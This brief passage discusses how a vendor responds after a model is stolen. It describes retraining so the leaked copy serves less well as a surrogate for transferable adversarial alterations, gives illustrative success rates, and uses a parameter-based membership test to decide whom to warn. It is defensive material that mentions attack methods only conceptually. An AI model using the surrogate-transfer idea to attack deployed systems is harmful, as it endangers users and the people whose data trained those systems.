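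The vendor can retrain the model to make the stolen version a less useful surrogate, then measure the effect by testing alterations made on the old version against the new one. Suppose 80% of the alterations work on the old version and 55% work on the new one, while an attacker without any leaked file succeeds 30% of the time. Retraining has then removed only half of the thief's advantage. A new architecture and different starting weights might remove more.

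Retraining does not protect people whose data was used to train the stolen version. The membership test that uses the model's parameters shows which of them are most exposed, so the vendor can use it to decide whom to warn first.
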